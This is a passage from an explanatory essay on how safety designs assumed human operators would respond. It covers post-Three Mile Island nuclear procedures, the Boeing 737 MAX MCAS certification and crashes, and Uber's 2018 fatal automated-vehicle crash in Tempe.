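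The approach spread widely. Colquhoun and colleagues report that every Western country with a sizable nuclear program came to recognize its benefits, and EDF Energy bases the emergency procedures for a newer reactor design on the state of the plant. The US Department of Energy's Advanced Test Reactor also adopted it, and *Developing an Emergency Procedures Writers' Guide* gives the industry's success with it as the reason. But adoption is weak evidence that the approach works, because plants had to change their procedures anyway and engineers could find the logic convincing without measuring the results. No American power reactor core has melted in the decades since, which suggests that safety improved. But training, staffing, instruments and procedures all changed within a few years, so the record cannot show how much the procedures contributed.

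Crews have had mixed results with the new procedures. Half of the Halden simulator crews, who used procedures of this type, still failed the task with the missing radiation readings. Relief valves kept sticking in real plants, and crews got better at noticing. At the Ginna plant in New York in 1982, operators deliberately opened the relief valve during an emergency, saw that it had not closed and shut the block valve. This was easier than at Three Mile Island because they had just used the valve and were watching it.

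Davis-Besse lost all its feedwater in June 1985. The relief valve stuck open again, and this time an operator closed the block valve promptly. The new safety parameter display was out of order. With both steam generators nearly dry, the procedure told the crew to start a form of cooling that would have spilled radioactive water into the reactor building. The shift supervisor held off, expecting the feedwater to return within minutes, and it did.

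## Boeing 737 MAX: certification on an assumed pilot reaction

Boeing put its assumptions about 737 MAX pilots in writing, whereas the designers of Three Mile Island left many of their assumptions about its operators unstated. Boeing tested some of its assumptions in a simulator and used them to decide how rare a dangerous malfunction had to be. The FAA approved the aircraft in March 2017.

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months. Lion Air flight 610 fell into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 hit a field southeast of Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. All 346 people on the two flights died. In both crashes, one faulty sensor caused a flight-control function called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly, and the pilots did not respond the way Boeing had assumed they would.

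### What MCAS did

The MAX is the fourth generation of the 737, which the FAA first certified in 1967. It has larger engines than its predecessor, and Boeing found early in the design that they tended to pitch the nose up at a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If that angle grows too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift. Boeing altered the aircraft's shape and added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counter the tendency. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US accident investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes the system and Boeing's case for it.

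MCAS worked by tilting the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. Pilots normally raise or lower the nose with the elevator, a hinged surface on the stabilizer's rear edge, which they move by pulling or pushing the control column. To hold the nose at a new angle without constantly pulling or pushing, they trim the aircraft by tilting the whole stabilizer with thumb switches on the control wheel. If the stabilizer is badly out of trim, they have to hold the column against a heavy force, and beyond some point even full elevator cannot compensate.

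MCAS could act only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted. It tilted the stabilizer to lower the nose if the measured angle of attack passed a threshold. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with their thumb switches, but if the measured angle was still high, MCAS started again five seconds after they let go. They could also disconnect the electric trim motor with two cutout switches and then move the stabilizer by hand with a wheel beside the seat.

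The 737 has a small vane on each side of the nose to measure the angle of attack, and MCAS read only one of them at a time. When the vane works, lowering the nose reduces the measured angle, and MCAS then returns the stabilizer to where it was. If the vane is stuck at a high reading, the reading stays high however far the nose drops, so MCAS does not return the stabilizer. The false reading also causes errors in the airspeed and altitude shown on the same side of the cockpit, and it sets off the stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall.

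A short correction by the pilot could make matters worse because using the trim switches re-armed MCAS. If MCAS tilted the stabilizer by 2.5 degrees and the pilot trimmed back one degree, the aircraft was still 1.5 degrees out of trim. Five seconds later, MCAS could add another 2.5 degrees, for a total of 4.

### From 0.6 degrees to 2.5

Boeing first assessed the hazards of MCAS in late 2012, when the software could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016 the company expanded MCAS to improve the aircraft's behavior near a stall at low speed. Air pushes less on the tail at low speed, so the stabilizer must move farther to have the same effect. The new limit was 2.5 degrees at low speed, about four times the original, and fell to 0.65 degrees at high speed.

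The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by Indonesia's transport safety committee, the KNKT, describes how Boeing then reviewed its hazard ratings and left them unchanged. Pilots in the simulator rated a full low-speed activation as minor. High-speed activations had always been more serious, and their limit had barely changed, so Boeing kept the old overall rating. It ran no new simulator test of a three-second runaway at low speed, because the stabilizer could not reach its new limit in three seconds.

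The reasoning is plausible for a single activation that the pilot corrects, but both accident flights had more than one. The first activation on each flight moved the stabilizer by 2.3 to 2.5 units on the cockpit trim scale (one unit is about one degree), which is close to the full low-speed allowance.

Pilots did not know about MCAS before the first crash, because their manuals did not explain it. Boeing wanted airlines to be able to move pilots from the older 737 to the MAX without simulator sessions. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, has a chapter on that training goal and describes how references to MCAS were removed from pilot materials.

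### The case for a "major" rating

Boeing's engineers asked what would happen if MCAS moved the stabilizer when it should not. According to the NTSB, their answer relied on four assumptions, which the company used for flight-control hazards on all its models:

1. Pilots readily recognize an uncommanded movement and can counter it by moving the controls in the normal way, without a special procedure.
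2. Countering it takes no exceptional skill or strength.
3. Pilots act immediately to relieve heavy control forces, by retrimming or by changing the aircraft's configuration or flight conditions.
4. Pilots follow the emergency procedures they have memorized.

The third assumption came almost word for word from AC 25-7C, the FAA's 2012 guide to flight tests. The guide discusses the forces a pilot feels while regaining control after a failure. It says that the pilot "will take immediate action to reduce or eliminate such forces", and that they therefore do not last for any significant time.

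That sentence affects how strong a pilot needs to be. In certification tests, US rules allow a two-handed pull on the column of up to 75 pounds (34 kg) for a short time, but only 10 pounds (4.5 kg) for a long time. If pilots always retrim at once, a heavy pull after a failure is short-term. Otherwise, they may have to hold the column for minutes against a force that the rules allow only briefly.

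Boeing concluded from the four assumptions and its simulator tests that pilots would notice the trim wheel turning, the column growing heavy or the nose dropping. It also concluded that they could return to level flight with the column alone or with trim. If the nose-down movement continued, Boeing expected them to recognize a runaway stabilizer and follow the procedure for it, which includes moving the cutout switches. Boeing therefore rated an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major".

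That rating allowed the malfunction to occur 10,000 times as often as a catastrophic one. Under the FAA's current limits, a fleet flying a million hours a year could have ten major failures a year, but only one catastrophic failure in a thousand years. KNKT cites the 1988 guidance, which had only three severity classes, and gives the limit for "major" as one in ten million hours. Under that limit, the same fleet could have one major failure every ten years, which is still 100 times the rate allowed for catastrophic failures. The NTSB reports that Boeing used the four-class scheme, in which a major failure has to be "remote", a term that corresponds to the current limit of one in 100,000 hours.

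A catastrophic rating would also have ruled out relying on a single vane, because no single fault may cause a catastrophic failure. The rating depended on how pilots were assumed to respond. If a malfunction occurs once in 100,000 hours and may destroy an aircraft no more than once in a billion hours, at most one crew in 10,000 can fail to handle it. Boeing did not have to show a success rate close to that, because FAA guidance let it treat an acceptable crew response as certain.

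The FAA could not check every such judgment itself. US law lets it delegate approvals to qualified staff at the manufacturer, and KNKT quotes a 2011 government audit finding that delegates at one aircraft maker made about 90 percent of the compliance decisions for a new design.

### What the simulator left out

Boeing tested its assumptions in a full-motion simulator. It moved the stabilizer at the speed and for the time that MCAS would have, to see whether pilots could recover. The trim wheel turned, the control column grew heavy and the nose went down. Boeing let the stabilizer move to the MCAS limit and beyond before the pilots acted, and they could still recover with the elevator alone.

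But Boeing did not simulate what caused the movement. It told the NTSB that it was testing the response to an unwanted activation, whatever the cause. The pilots in the simulator therefore had no stick shaker and no messages that the speed and altitude readings on the two sides differed. In a real vane failure, those cues come first, and each can point to a different checklist. The simulator pilots had one problem with one visible symptom, so even a fair test of their response gives little evidence of how pilots would respond to a real vane failure.

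Boeing's written safety assessment of the stabilizer trim also omitted these side effects. A separate FAA rule requires that pilots be able to understand alerts even when several appear at once, but nobody had to assess what a crew would do about the stabilizer while the other alerts were sounding. In 2002, a joint study by the FAA and industry found no available method for estimating the probability of human error with a particular design, and called for better ways to validate assumed human responses. The NTSB quoted that study in 2019 when it recommended that the FAA develop such methods.

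Boeing also used a short reaction time. One hazard it rated was an activation equivalent to a three-second runaway. KNKT notes that Boeing also considered an activation lasting until the pilot responded, and gave it the same severity. On the Ethiopian flight, the stabilizer moved 2.5 units in nine seconds, so at that rate it would have moved about 0.8 units in three seconds.

Boeing had evidence that a slower response could be much worse. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reports that one of the company's test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond to an uncommanded activation in a simulator, and found the result "catastrophic". According to the committee, Boeing did not tell the FAA. This was one pilot in one scenario, but it was a good reason to run more trials, because the rating depended on nearly every airline pilot doing better than a professional test pilot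 had.

Both accident crews took about that long to respond to the first activation. Lion Air's captain began trimming the nose up 11 seconds after it started, and Ethiopian's after about 12. Neither delay was fatal in itself, since Lion Air 610 flew on for another nine minutes. The test pilot's finding shows that the rating was sensitive to an assumption Boeing had barely tested, but it does not directly explain the crashes.

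### Three flights with the same failure

The first crew to face the malfunction landed safely. They were flying a two-month-old Lion Air MAX whose left vane an engineer had replaced in Denpasar, on Bali, on 28 October 2018. The replacement, taken from another aircraft, read about 20 degrees too high. The engineer did not record the readings from the installation test, and KNKT found that the photographs he supplied of the test showed a different aircraft.

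That evening the aircraft left for Jakarta as flight 43. The captain's stick shaker started as the nose lifted and continued for the entire flight, and his speed and altitude readings were lower than the first officer's. After the flaps retracted, MCAS trimmed the nose down for 10 seconds. The crew trimmed it back up, and the same thing happened again. Aviation Safety Network records that the first officer was flying and that the captain used the cutout switches to turn off the electric trim motor after three automatic nose-down movements. The captain then switched the motor back on, but the problem returned almost at once and he switched it off again. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit gave the crew a third observer. They ran three checklists and trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight.

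After landing, the captain reported the disagreeing speeds and altitudes and a warning light. FlightGlobal reports that he did not log the stick shaker, the runaway stabilizer or his use of the cutout switches, and that the crew had put the switches back to normal. The MAX had an alert for disagreement between the two vanes, but it did not work on this aircraft, so the crew had no such alert to report. A mechanic flushed the air-pressure lines, cleaned an electrical connector and released the aircraft at 2:30 a.m. As with Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island, one crew had worked out what to do and the next crew did not hear about it.

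Flight 610 took off at 6:20 a.m. with the same aircraft and a different crew. The captain had more than 5,000 hours on the 737 and had passed all his checks. The first officer had more than 4,000, though instructors had noted problems with manual flying and situational awareness. The stick shaker started at liftoff, the speed disagreement appeared within about ten seconds, and the altitude disagreement half a minute later. Within a minute of takeoff, the captain asked for the memorized steps for unreliable airspeed, and the first officer did not respond.

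When the flaps retracted two minutes into the flight, MCAS trimmed the nose down for 10 seconds and the aircraft lost about 600 feet (180 m). The crew extended the flaps again, which delayed the later series of activations. Meanwhile, the first officer needed more than a minute to find the checklist for unreliable airspeed. Just as he began to read it, the flaps retracted again. KNKT found no discussion of the retraction on the voice recording.

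For the next five minutes, MCAS pushed the nose down about every 15 seconds. The captain trimmed it back up each time, usually within 2 to 7 seconds, and kept the stabilizer between about 4.5 and 6.3 units, but neither pilot used the cutout switches. The first officer was reading the airspeed checklist and answering air traffic control, which issued six heading instructions in under four minutes.

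The captain then asked the first officer to take over. The first officer used shorter bursts of nose-up trim than the captain had, and the stabilizer went from 5.4 units to 0.3 within about 45 seconds. He was pulling on the column with 93 pounds (42 kg) of force and told the captain that the aircraft was flying down. The captain answered, "It's ok." The recording ended about a minute after the handover.

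Nine days after that crash, the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions to the flight manual. They listed the symptoms of a false angle-of-attack reading and told pilots to use the runaway stabilizer procedure and leave the cutout switches off for the rest of the flight. A note added that pilots could use electric trim to relieve the column forces before moving the switches.

The Ethiopian crew therefore had, at least on paper, guidance that the Lion Air crews had lacked. *Accident du Boeing 737 immatriculé ET-AVJ et exploité par Ethiopian Airlines*, from France's accident investigation bureau (BEA), reconstructs their flight. Shortly after takeoff the left vane failed, most likely because a bird hit it, and its reading jumped to 74.5 degrees while the right one stayed near 15. The stick shaker started. Messages about speed and altitude disagreement appeared within seven seconds, but the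 crew never mentioned them and probably did not see them. The captain engaged the autopilot on the third attempt, but it disconnected after 33 seconds.

After the flaps retracted, MCAS ran for nine seconds and moved the stabilizer from 4.6 units to 2.1. The captain pulled back hard but trimmed up for only about two seconds. When MCAS started again, he trimmed for nine seconds while the crew moved the cutout switches, within about 40 seconds of the first activation. The switches worked, since a third MCAS command had no effect.

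But the crew had cut off the motor when the stabilizer was at 2.3 units, still well out of trim. The captain was pulling on the column with about 80 pounds (36 kg) of force, eight times the long-term limit in the certification rules. The engines were still at takeoff thrust, and the aircraft accelerated past its maximum operating speed, which made the column and the manual trim wheel even harder to move. After more than two minutes, someone apparently switched the motor back on, and the crew briefly trimmed the nose up twice. Five seconds later MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the aircraft dived into the ground.

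| | Lion Air 43 | Lion Air 610 | Ethiopian 302 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between the vanes | about 20° | about 20° | up to 59° |
| First nose-down movement | 10 seconds | 10 seconds | 9 seconds |
| Crew's use of electric trim | countered each movement | countered more than 20, but not the last few fully | countered the first only partly, the second fully |
| Cutout switches | used after three movements | not used | used within about 40 seconds, later apparently reversed |
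| Guidance on MCAS | none | none | written notice from the airline |
| Outcome | landed in Jakarta | crashed after about 11 minutes | crashed after about 6 minutes |

None of the three crews responded the way Boeing had assumed. Lion Air 610's captain did what the third assumption called for more than 20 times, but did not perform the memorized procedure that the fourth required. The Ethiopian crew used the cutout switches quickly but did not first relieve the forces on the column. Even the crew that landed needed three activations to recognize the problem.

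MCAS's intermittent movements help explain the Lion Air captain's response. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognize a continuous nose-down movement as a runaway stabilizer, but MCAS stopped whenever the captain trimmed and started again a few seconds later, so each time he seemed to have fixed the problem. KNKT concluded, in findings reproduced by AirInsight, that nothing in the cockpit let the crew connect the movement directly with the runaway procedure, and that MAX training had not covered the procedure again. It also found that pilots could not counter the accumulated movement with the elevator alone, although Boeing had assumed they could.

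### Whether the pilots were to blame

Arab News reports that after the Lion Air crash, Boeing argued that a procedure for stopping an unwanted activation already existed and that the previous day's pilots, who survived, had used it. Boeing also said that Indonesia's preliminary report did not state whether the pilots of flight 610 had used it.

KNKT attributed the Lion Air crash to both the aircraft and people. Molloy (2019), in *Lion Air Flight 610*, counts nine contributing factors in KNKT's final report. In Molloy's reading, KNKT treated Boeing's design as the start of a chain of events that led to the crash only in combination with the other factors. According to The Jakarta Post (2019), the committee told the victims' families that the assumptions about pilots had followed industry guidelines but turned out to be wrong, and that the lack of guidance on MCAS had made it harder for crews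 to respond.

The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau took a narrower view. Its *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) gives one probable cause, which Werfelman (2023), in *Uncommanded Inputs*, describes as "repetitive and uncommanded" nose-down commands from MCAS. All the contributing factors in the report also concern MCAS.

The American and French agencies that had assisted the investigation publicly objected to the final report on ET302, a step that Flightradar24's *Ethiopian ET302 final report released, NTSB and BEA issue comments* calls highly unusual. According to AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* (2023), neither agency disputed Boeing's role. The American agency argued that a crew following the existing procedures could have recovered the aircraft even with MCAS pushing the nose down.

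The French comments are more detailed. The BEA says that the crew should have disconnected the automatic throttle as soon as the stick shaker started, and that the captain should not have kept trying to engage the autopilot. It criticizes the crew for using too little trim and for leaving the engines at takeoff thrust. It also says that the first officer, who had about 300 hours of total flying experience, seemed overwhelmed, and that the two pilots never discussed what was wrong. The airline had sent out the new MCAS information through a tablet application that gave the airline no way to know whether pilots had understood it.

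These criticisms are well supported, and different actions might well have saved the aircraft. But they do not justify Boeing's assumption, which was a prediction about pilots in general. Serious mistakes by a crew can also show that this prediction was wrong, unless such mistakes are so rare that an assessor could reasonably have ignored them.

The service record makes the assumption about pilot reactions very hard to believe. The "major" rating allowed at most one failed crew in 10,000. Three crews are known to have faced the malfunction in service, and two of them crashed. If crews failed independently at a rate of one in 10,000, the chance of two or more crashes in three flights would be about one in 30 million. Three flights are far too few to estimate the real rate, and two of them involved the same airline and the same faulty vane, but the true rate must have been far higher than the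 rating allowed.

The best counterevidence comes from simulator sessions during the Ethiopian investigation. The BEA reports that the pilots found it instinctive to use as much electric trim as they needed to relieve the force on the control column. This suggests that many crews would have done better than the Ethiopian captain. But the pilots in the simulator presumably knew they were there to study MCAS, and even if most crews would have done the same in flight, that is far fewer than 9,999 in 10,000.

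The BEA's main complaint, about what the Ethiopian crew did before MCAS activated, also supports the NTSB's. During that time the crew were dealing with a stick shaker and false readings that had started seconds after takeoff, effects of the vane failure that Boeing had left out of its simulator tests. By the time the stabilizer moved, they were already stressed, flying fast and confused about their airspeed. The NTSB compared the crashes with the loss of Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic in 2009, when a run of messages about blocked speed sensors did not help the pilots work out what had failed.

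Whether the crew could have recovered the Ethiopian aircraft is still disputed, and the answer probably depends on the moment. They would have had a much better chance with more trim and less thrust in the first minute, but no chance after the last MCAS activation, at about 500 knots and with the nose more than 40 degrees down. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* contends that Ethiopia's investigators left useful safety lessons unexplored by passing over the pilots' performance. An airline that reads only about MCAS may see no reason to change how it trains new first officers or checks that pilots have understood a bulletin.

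### MCAS after the redesign

Regulators around the world grounded the MAX after the second crash, and the FAA cleared it to fly again in November 2020, about 20 months later. By then Boeing had changed MCAS so that much less depends on the pilots' reaction. The software now compares the readings from both vanes, and if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees with the flaps up, it switches MCAS off for the rest of the flight. On all three flights, the readings differed by at least three times that much.

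MCAS can now activate only once each time the angle of attack becomes high, so a brief touch of the trim switches no longer re-arms it. Boeing also limited how far MCAS can move the stabilizer, so that pilots can always overcome it by pulling on the column. A crew that diagnoses the problem slowly, or not at all, should still be able to keep the aircraft level.

The second vane makes an unwanted activation far less likely. Suppose, for illustration, that each vane fails with a high reading once in 100,000 flight hours. If the failures are independent, both vanes fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. Ice or a repeated maintenance error could affect both at once, so joint failures would be more frequent than that. The limits on movement and repetition offer protection when both vanes fail together.

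The FAA also required airlines to give pilots simulator training on MCAS and on a false angle-of-attack reading before they flew the MAX again. Boeing revised the checklists and made the alert for mismatched angle-of-attack readings work on every aircraft. A failed vane can still trigger the stick shaker and cause wrong speed and altitude readings on one side of the cockpit, so crews have to recognize that failure. Unlike the FAA, European regulators allowed pilots to silence a false stick shaker by pulling its circuit breaker.

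## Uber's 2018 fatal crash: the safety driver as the last safeguard

On 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV fitted with Uber's experimental automated driving system killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. Uber was testing the car on public roads, and no regulator had certified it. Uber's own test program assumed that the safety driver, an operator in the driver's seat, would notice any danger the software mishandled and take over. Rafaela Vasquez was the operator that night.

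Arizona made the same assumption when it permitted testing. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes two state orders. The first, from 2015, required only that someone, inside or outside the vehicle, direct its movement if necessary. The second, issued 17 days before the crash, required companies testing empty cars to declare in writing that the cars met federal standards and could reach a reasonably safe state if the system failed. Companies with a person in the car did not have to declare anything. Arizona thus relied on the operator's presence without requiring evidence that the operator would be watching.

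NHTSA had no standards for automated driving systems. It invited developers to submit safety reports, but did not require or evaluate them.

### Six seconds on Mill Avenue

Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road at 9:58 p.m., at a place without a crosswalk. The car had been driving itself for 19 minutes and was approaching at about 45 mph (72 km/h). NTSB investigators reconstructed what followed from the car's data and its cameras:

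| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| about 6 | Vasquez looks down toward the bottom of the center console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg; the software labels her a vehicle, outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | The label changes to "other", an unknown object assumed to be stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | The label switches between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | The label changes to "bicycle" |
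| 1.5 | The label is "other" again, now partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | The label is "bicycle", fully in the car's path; steering around it is no longer possible, and a one-second delay on braking begins |
| about 1 | Vasquez looks up |
| 0.2 | The delay ends, an alert sounds, and the software starts a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | Vasquez takes the steering wheel |
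| 0 | The car hits Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h) |

The software used an object's label and earlier positions to predict its path. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded those positions, so a woman walking steadily across the road kept reappearing as a new object that seemed to be standing still. When a label lasted long enough to build up a history, the software predicted that she would travel along the next lane, as a car or a bicycle would.

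The software also made no allowance for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber knew that people did this. Its operators met such pedestrians routinely, and its training course used motorized dummies to teach operators to look out for them.

### The one-second delay

Uber's engineers worried that the software would brake violently for something that was not there, so they restricted what it could do in an emergency. They defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s² (about 0.7 g) or deceleration that built up faster than 5 m/s³. When the software detected one, it withheld braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. After that second, the car braked if the permitted braking could still prevent a collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed gradually, rather than braking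 hard to make the collision less severe.

The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* on the crash describes the operator as the "primary countermeasure" in such emergencies. Yet the car gave no signal when the one-second delay began, and the operator had only the view of the road to go on until an alert sounded a fifth of a second before impact.

The limits on braking mattered at least as much as the delay, which has attracted much of the attention. Deceleration could increase by only 5 m/s² each second, so reaching the permitted maximum of 7 m/s² would have taken 1.4 seconds, and only 1.2 seconds were left when the software recognized the danger. By a rough calculation, braking immediately within those limits would have cut the impact speed to around 35 mph. Preventing the crash would have required either stronger braking or earlier identification of what the software had detected.

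### Why Uber turned off the Volvo's emergency braking

The Volvo came with a factory-installed collision-avoidance system that could warn the driver and brake for pedestrians and cyclists, but Uber had set it to switch off whenever Uber's own software was driving. Volvo and Uber gave two reasons: the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no way to prioritize commands if both systems sent them. Federal rules did not require automatic emergency braking, so disabling it did not violate them.

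Volvo later simulated the crash with its own system switched on, in 20 versions that varied how Herzberg walked. The car missed her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly, and Volvo had an interest in the result. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organization, recreated the crash on a closed course with the same car model and a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

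With the Volvo's system off and Uber's own braking restricted, Vasquez was the last safeguard. Uber's procedures told operators to watch the road and the automation, keep their hands hovering above the wheel and a foot above the brake, and take over in an emergency. Operators also had to record unusual events on a tablet in the center of the dashboard.

The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. The car was leaving a curve when the radar first detected Herzberg, and drivers in a curve do not usually look beyond their own lane. The investigators therefore also measured the available time from 3.9 seconds before impact, when the road straightened and Herzberg was about 74 meters ahead. They calculated that an operator who braked fully within 1.9 seconds of that point would have stopped in time. An operator would have had two to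 four seconds to see her, understand that she was crossing and react, depending on when they first noticed her.

The evidence on visibility is less certain. Four days after the crash, a police officer driving the same car could make out a colleague in dark clothes with a bicycle from 194 meters away. But the officer was driving at 5 mph and presumably knew somebody would be standing there. Human factors consultant Marc Green argues in *Death By Uber 4* that some normal drivers would have hit Herzberg even if they had been watching the road.

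### One operator and few checks

When Vasquez began her training in 2017, each test car carried two people. One sat behind the wheel and watched the road, while the other sat in the passenger seat with a laptop, following the car's path and noting anything unusual. In September and October 2017, about five months before the crash, Uber gave both jobs to one person. The company told the NTSB that a new tablet had made note-taking simple enough for one operator and that the change let it put more cars on the road.

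The remaining operator now had to look away from the road at times to use the tablet. The car also no longer had a second person watching the road, whose presence, the NTSB observed, had reminded the driver of the job. Two people in the same car are not fully independent safeguards, but a colleague in the passenger seat would very likely have noticed a driver who kept looking down.

Each car had a camera pointed at the operator, so Uber could have checked its assumption that operators stayed attentive. Supervisors rarely looked at the recordings, and usually did so only after someone had reported a possible violation. They still found 18 operators who had broken the ban on phones between April 2017 and February 2018. Uber fired nine and retrained nine. Because the checks were not random, these cases are not a reliable measure of how common phone use was. But Uber had direct evidence of inattentive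 operators, and in the middle of that period it went from two people per car to one.

Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed a recording of Vasquez before the crash. She had no disciplinary record, and Uber had rewarded her for her performance in the last quarter of 2017. The criteria for the reward were professionalism, collaboration and initiative, none of which measured whether she watched the road.

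The work encouraged automation complacency. Vasquez was on her second lap of an 18-kilometer loop that she had completed 73 times with the software driving, and Uber's fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times. No one at the company worked solely on assessing the risks of testing on public roads. The head of operations also handled safety but had no experience in safety management.

### Where Vasquez was looking

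The camera showed that Vasquez spent 34 percent of the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads looking down toward the bottom of the center console, which operators' own accounts could not have established. If a hazard had appeared at a random moment in the drive, there would have been about a one-in-three chance that she was looking down.

Most of the safety driver's downward glances were short. In the almost three minutes before the crash, she looked down 23 times, and seven of those glances lasted at least three seconds. The longest of the whole trip, 26.5 seconds, came on the first lap, on the stretch of road where the crash later happened. At the speed limit there, a car covers more than 500 meters in that time.

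Accounts differ on what Vasquez was looking at. She told investigators that her personal phone was in her purse and that she had been attending to the tablet. The tablet's data showed no interaction near the time of the crash, and records from a video service showed her account had streamed a television show throughout the trip. The NTSB concluded that her personal phone had distracted her. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports a later account from her lawyers, who said she was reading a messaging program for Uber employees on a work phone on her knee while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat. If so, she was distracted by work, but she was still not watching the road.

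### Probable cause and contributing factors

In November 2019 the NTSB named as the probable cause Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the automation because of her phone. It listed these contributing factors:

- Uber's inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks, its ineffective oversight of operators, and its lack of adequate measures against their complacency, all of which the board traced to a poor safety culture
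- Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs
- insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing by Arizona's transportation department

Green finds this order astonishing. In the same report, the board explains that people are very poor at monitoring automation that seldom fails, and describes Vasquez's distraction as a typical effect of complacency. Green argues that if her behavior was the predictable result of her circumstances, the cause lies with whoever created those circumstances. Uber had the time, money and knowledge to prevent the crash, while Vasquez had a few seconds to do so. Green suspects that the board followed an old convention in accident investigation, which treats the event closest to the crash as the probable cause and earlier ones as contributing factors. By that standard, he says, Herzberg's decision to cross should have counted as a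 probable cause too.

The NTSB has a partial defense. Its reports do not assign fault or blame, and US law bars their use as evidence in lawsuits for damages. Green's claim that nobody could have stayed attentive on that route also explains a driver's mind wandering on the 73rd lap much better than it explains a television show running for the entire trip, which the board called deliberate.

But a deliberate violation can also be predictable. A company with hundreds of operators has to expect some of them to break the rules, and Uber had already caught 18 doing so. Bruce Landsberg, the board's vice chairman, wrote in a separate statement that the crash was "predictable and avoidable". He described Vasquez as complacent, and Uber's managers too, because they had removed the second operator when testing seemed to be going well.

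### The criminal case and the moral crumple zone

Fortune (2019) reports that in March 2019 a county attorney found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber and recommended that police investigate the operator, Vasquez, further. Prosecutors later charged her with negligent homicide. On 28 July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offense of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The plea left open whether the offense would be a felony or, if she completed probation, a misdemeanor.

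According to NHPR, the prosecutor said at the hearing that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", which was to keep her eyes on the road. Her lawyer replied that Uber should share the blame because putting her in the car without a second employee made a crash only a matter of time. Both accounts fit the evidence, since the prosecutor was describing what Vasquez owed to others on the road and her lawyer was describing how likely such a test program was to fail.

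Anthropologist Madeleine Elish names this pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure they had limited control over, which protects the technology's reputation. Elish posted an earlier version of the paper in 2016, two years before the crash. The 2019 version discusses the Uber case and notes that within days of the crash, Tempe's police chief was saying that Uber was probably not at fault and that the operator could face charges.

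Elish's main examples are Three Mile Island and Air France flight 447, and she links the pattern to certification. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take control. If it does and the handover still goes wrong, the pilot is the only part of the system that can have malfunctioned. She does not claim that every automated system works this way. In the 1980s, a software error caused the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, to give patients massive overdoses. The press blamed the computer, and investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer before the public heard of it.

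The Tempe crash only partly fits the idea. Vasquez had more control than the operators at Three Mile Island, who relied on misleading instruments. Nothing blocked her view, and the brakes would have worked if she had pressed them. The NTSB, whose final report came out after Elish's article, also criticized Uber at length. The criminal case is a closer fit, because only Vasquez was convicted, and no one was charged over the decisions to disable the Volvo's automatic braking and remove the second operator.

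### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash, and Arizona's governor suspended its permission a week later. It resumed in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, under very different conditions, which the NTSB describes:

| | At the time of the crash | From December 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Operators in the car | one | two |
| Top speed in testing | 45 mph | 25 mph |
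| Volvo's emergency braking | off | on |
| One-second delay before emergency braking | yes | no |
| Hard braking to soften an unavoidable crash | no | yes |
| Checks on attention | recordings, rarely viewed | chime in the car and a report to a supervisor after several seconds of looking away |
| Driving limits | 10 hours, with a break after at most 4.5 | 4 hours in the driver's seat per shift, with a break after 2 |

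Several of these changes made the operator's task easier or less critical. A car at 25 mph needs about a third of the stopping distance it needs at 44 mph. Within nine months, Uber removed the two obstacles to keeping the Volvo's system on by moving its own radars to a different frequency and working with Volvo to settle which system's braking commands took priority. The new software kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and it accounted for people crossing outside crosswalks. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact.

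The new camera also let Uber continuously check its assumption that operators would stay attentive, instead of relying on a written rule and occasional reviews of recordings. The NTSB said that the camera and the second operator only began to address the problem. An eye-tracking camera can detect an operator who is looking at a phone, but it may miss one who is facing the road and thinking about something else.

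According to Elish, Google had already changed the direction of its self-driving car program after deciding that it could not reasonably solve the "handoff problem". This problem arises when a car drives itself except in the hardest situations, where it needs a person to take over immediately.

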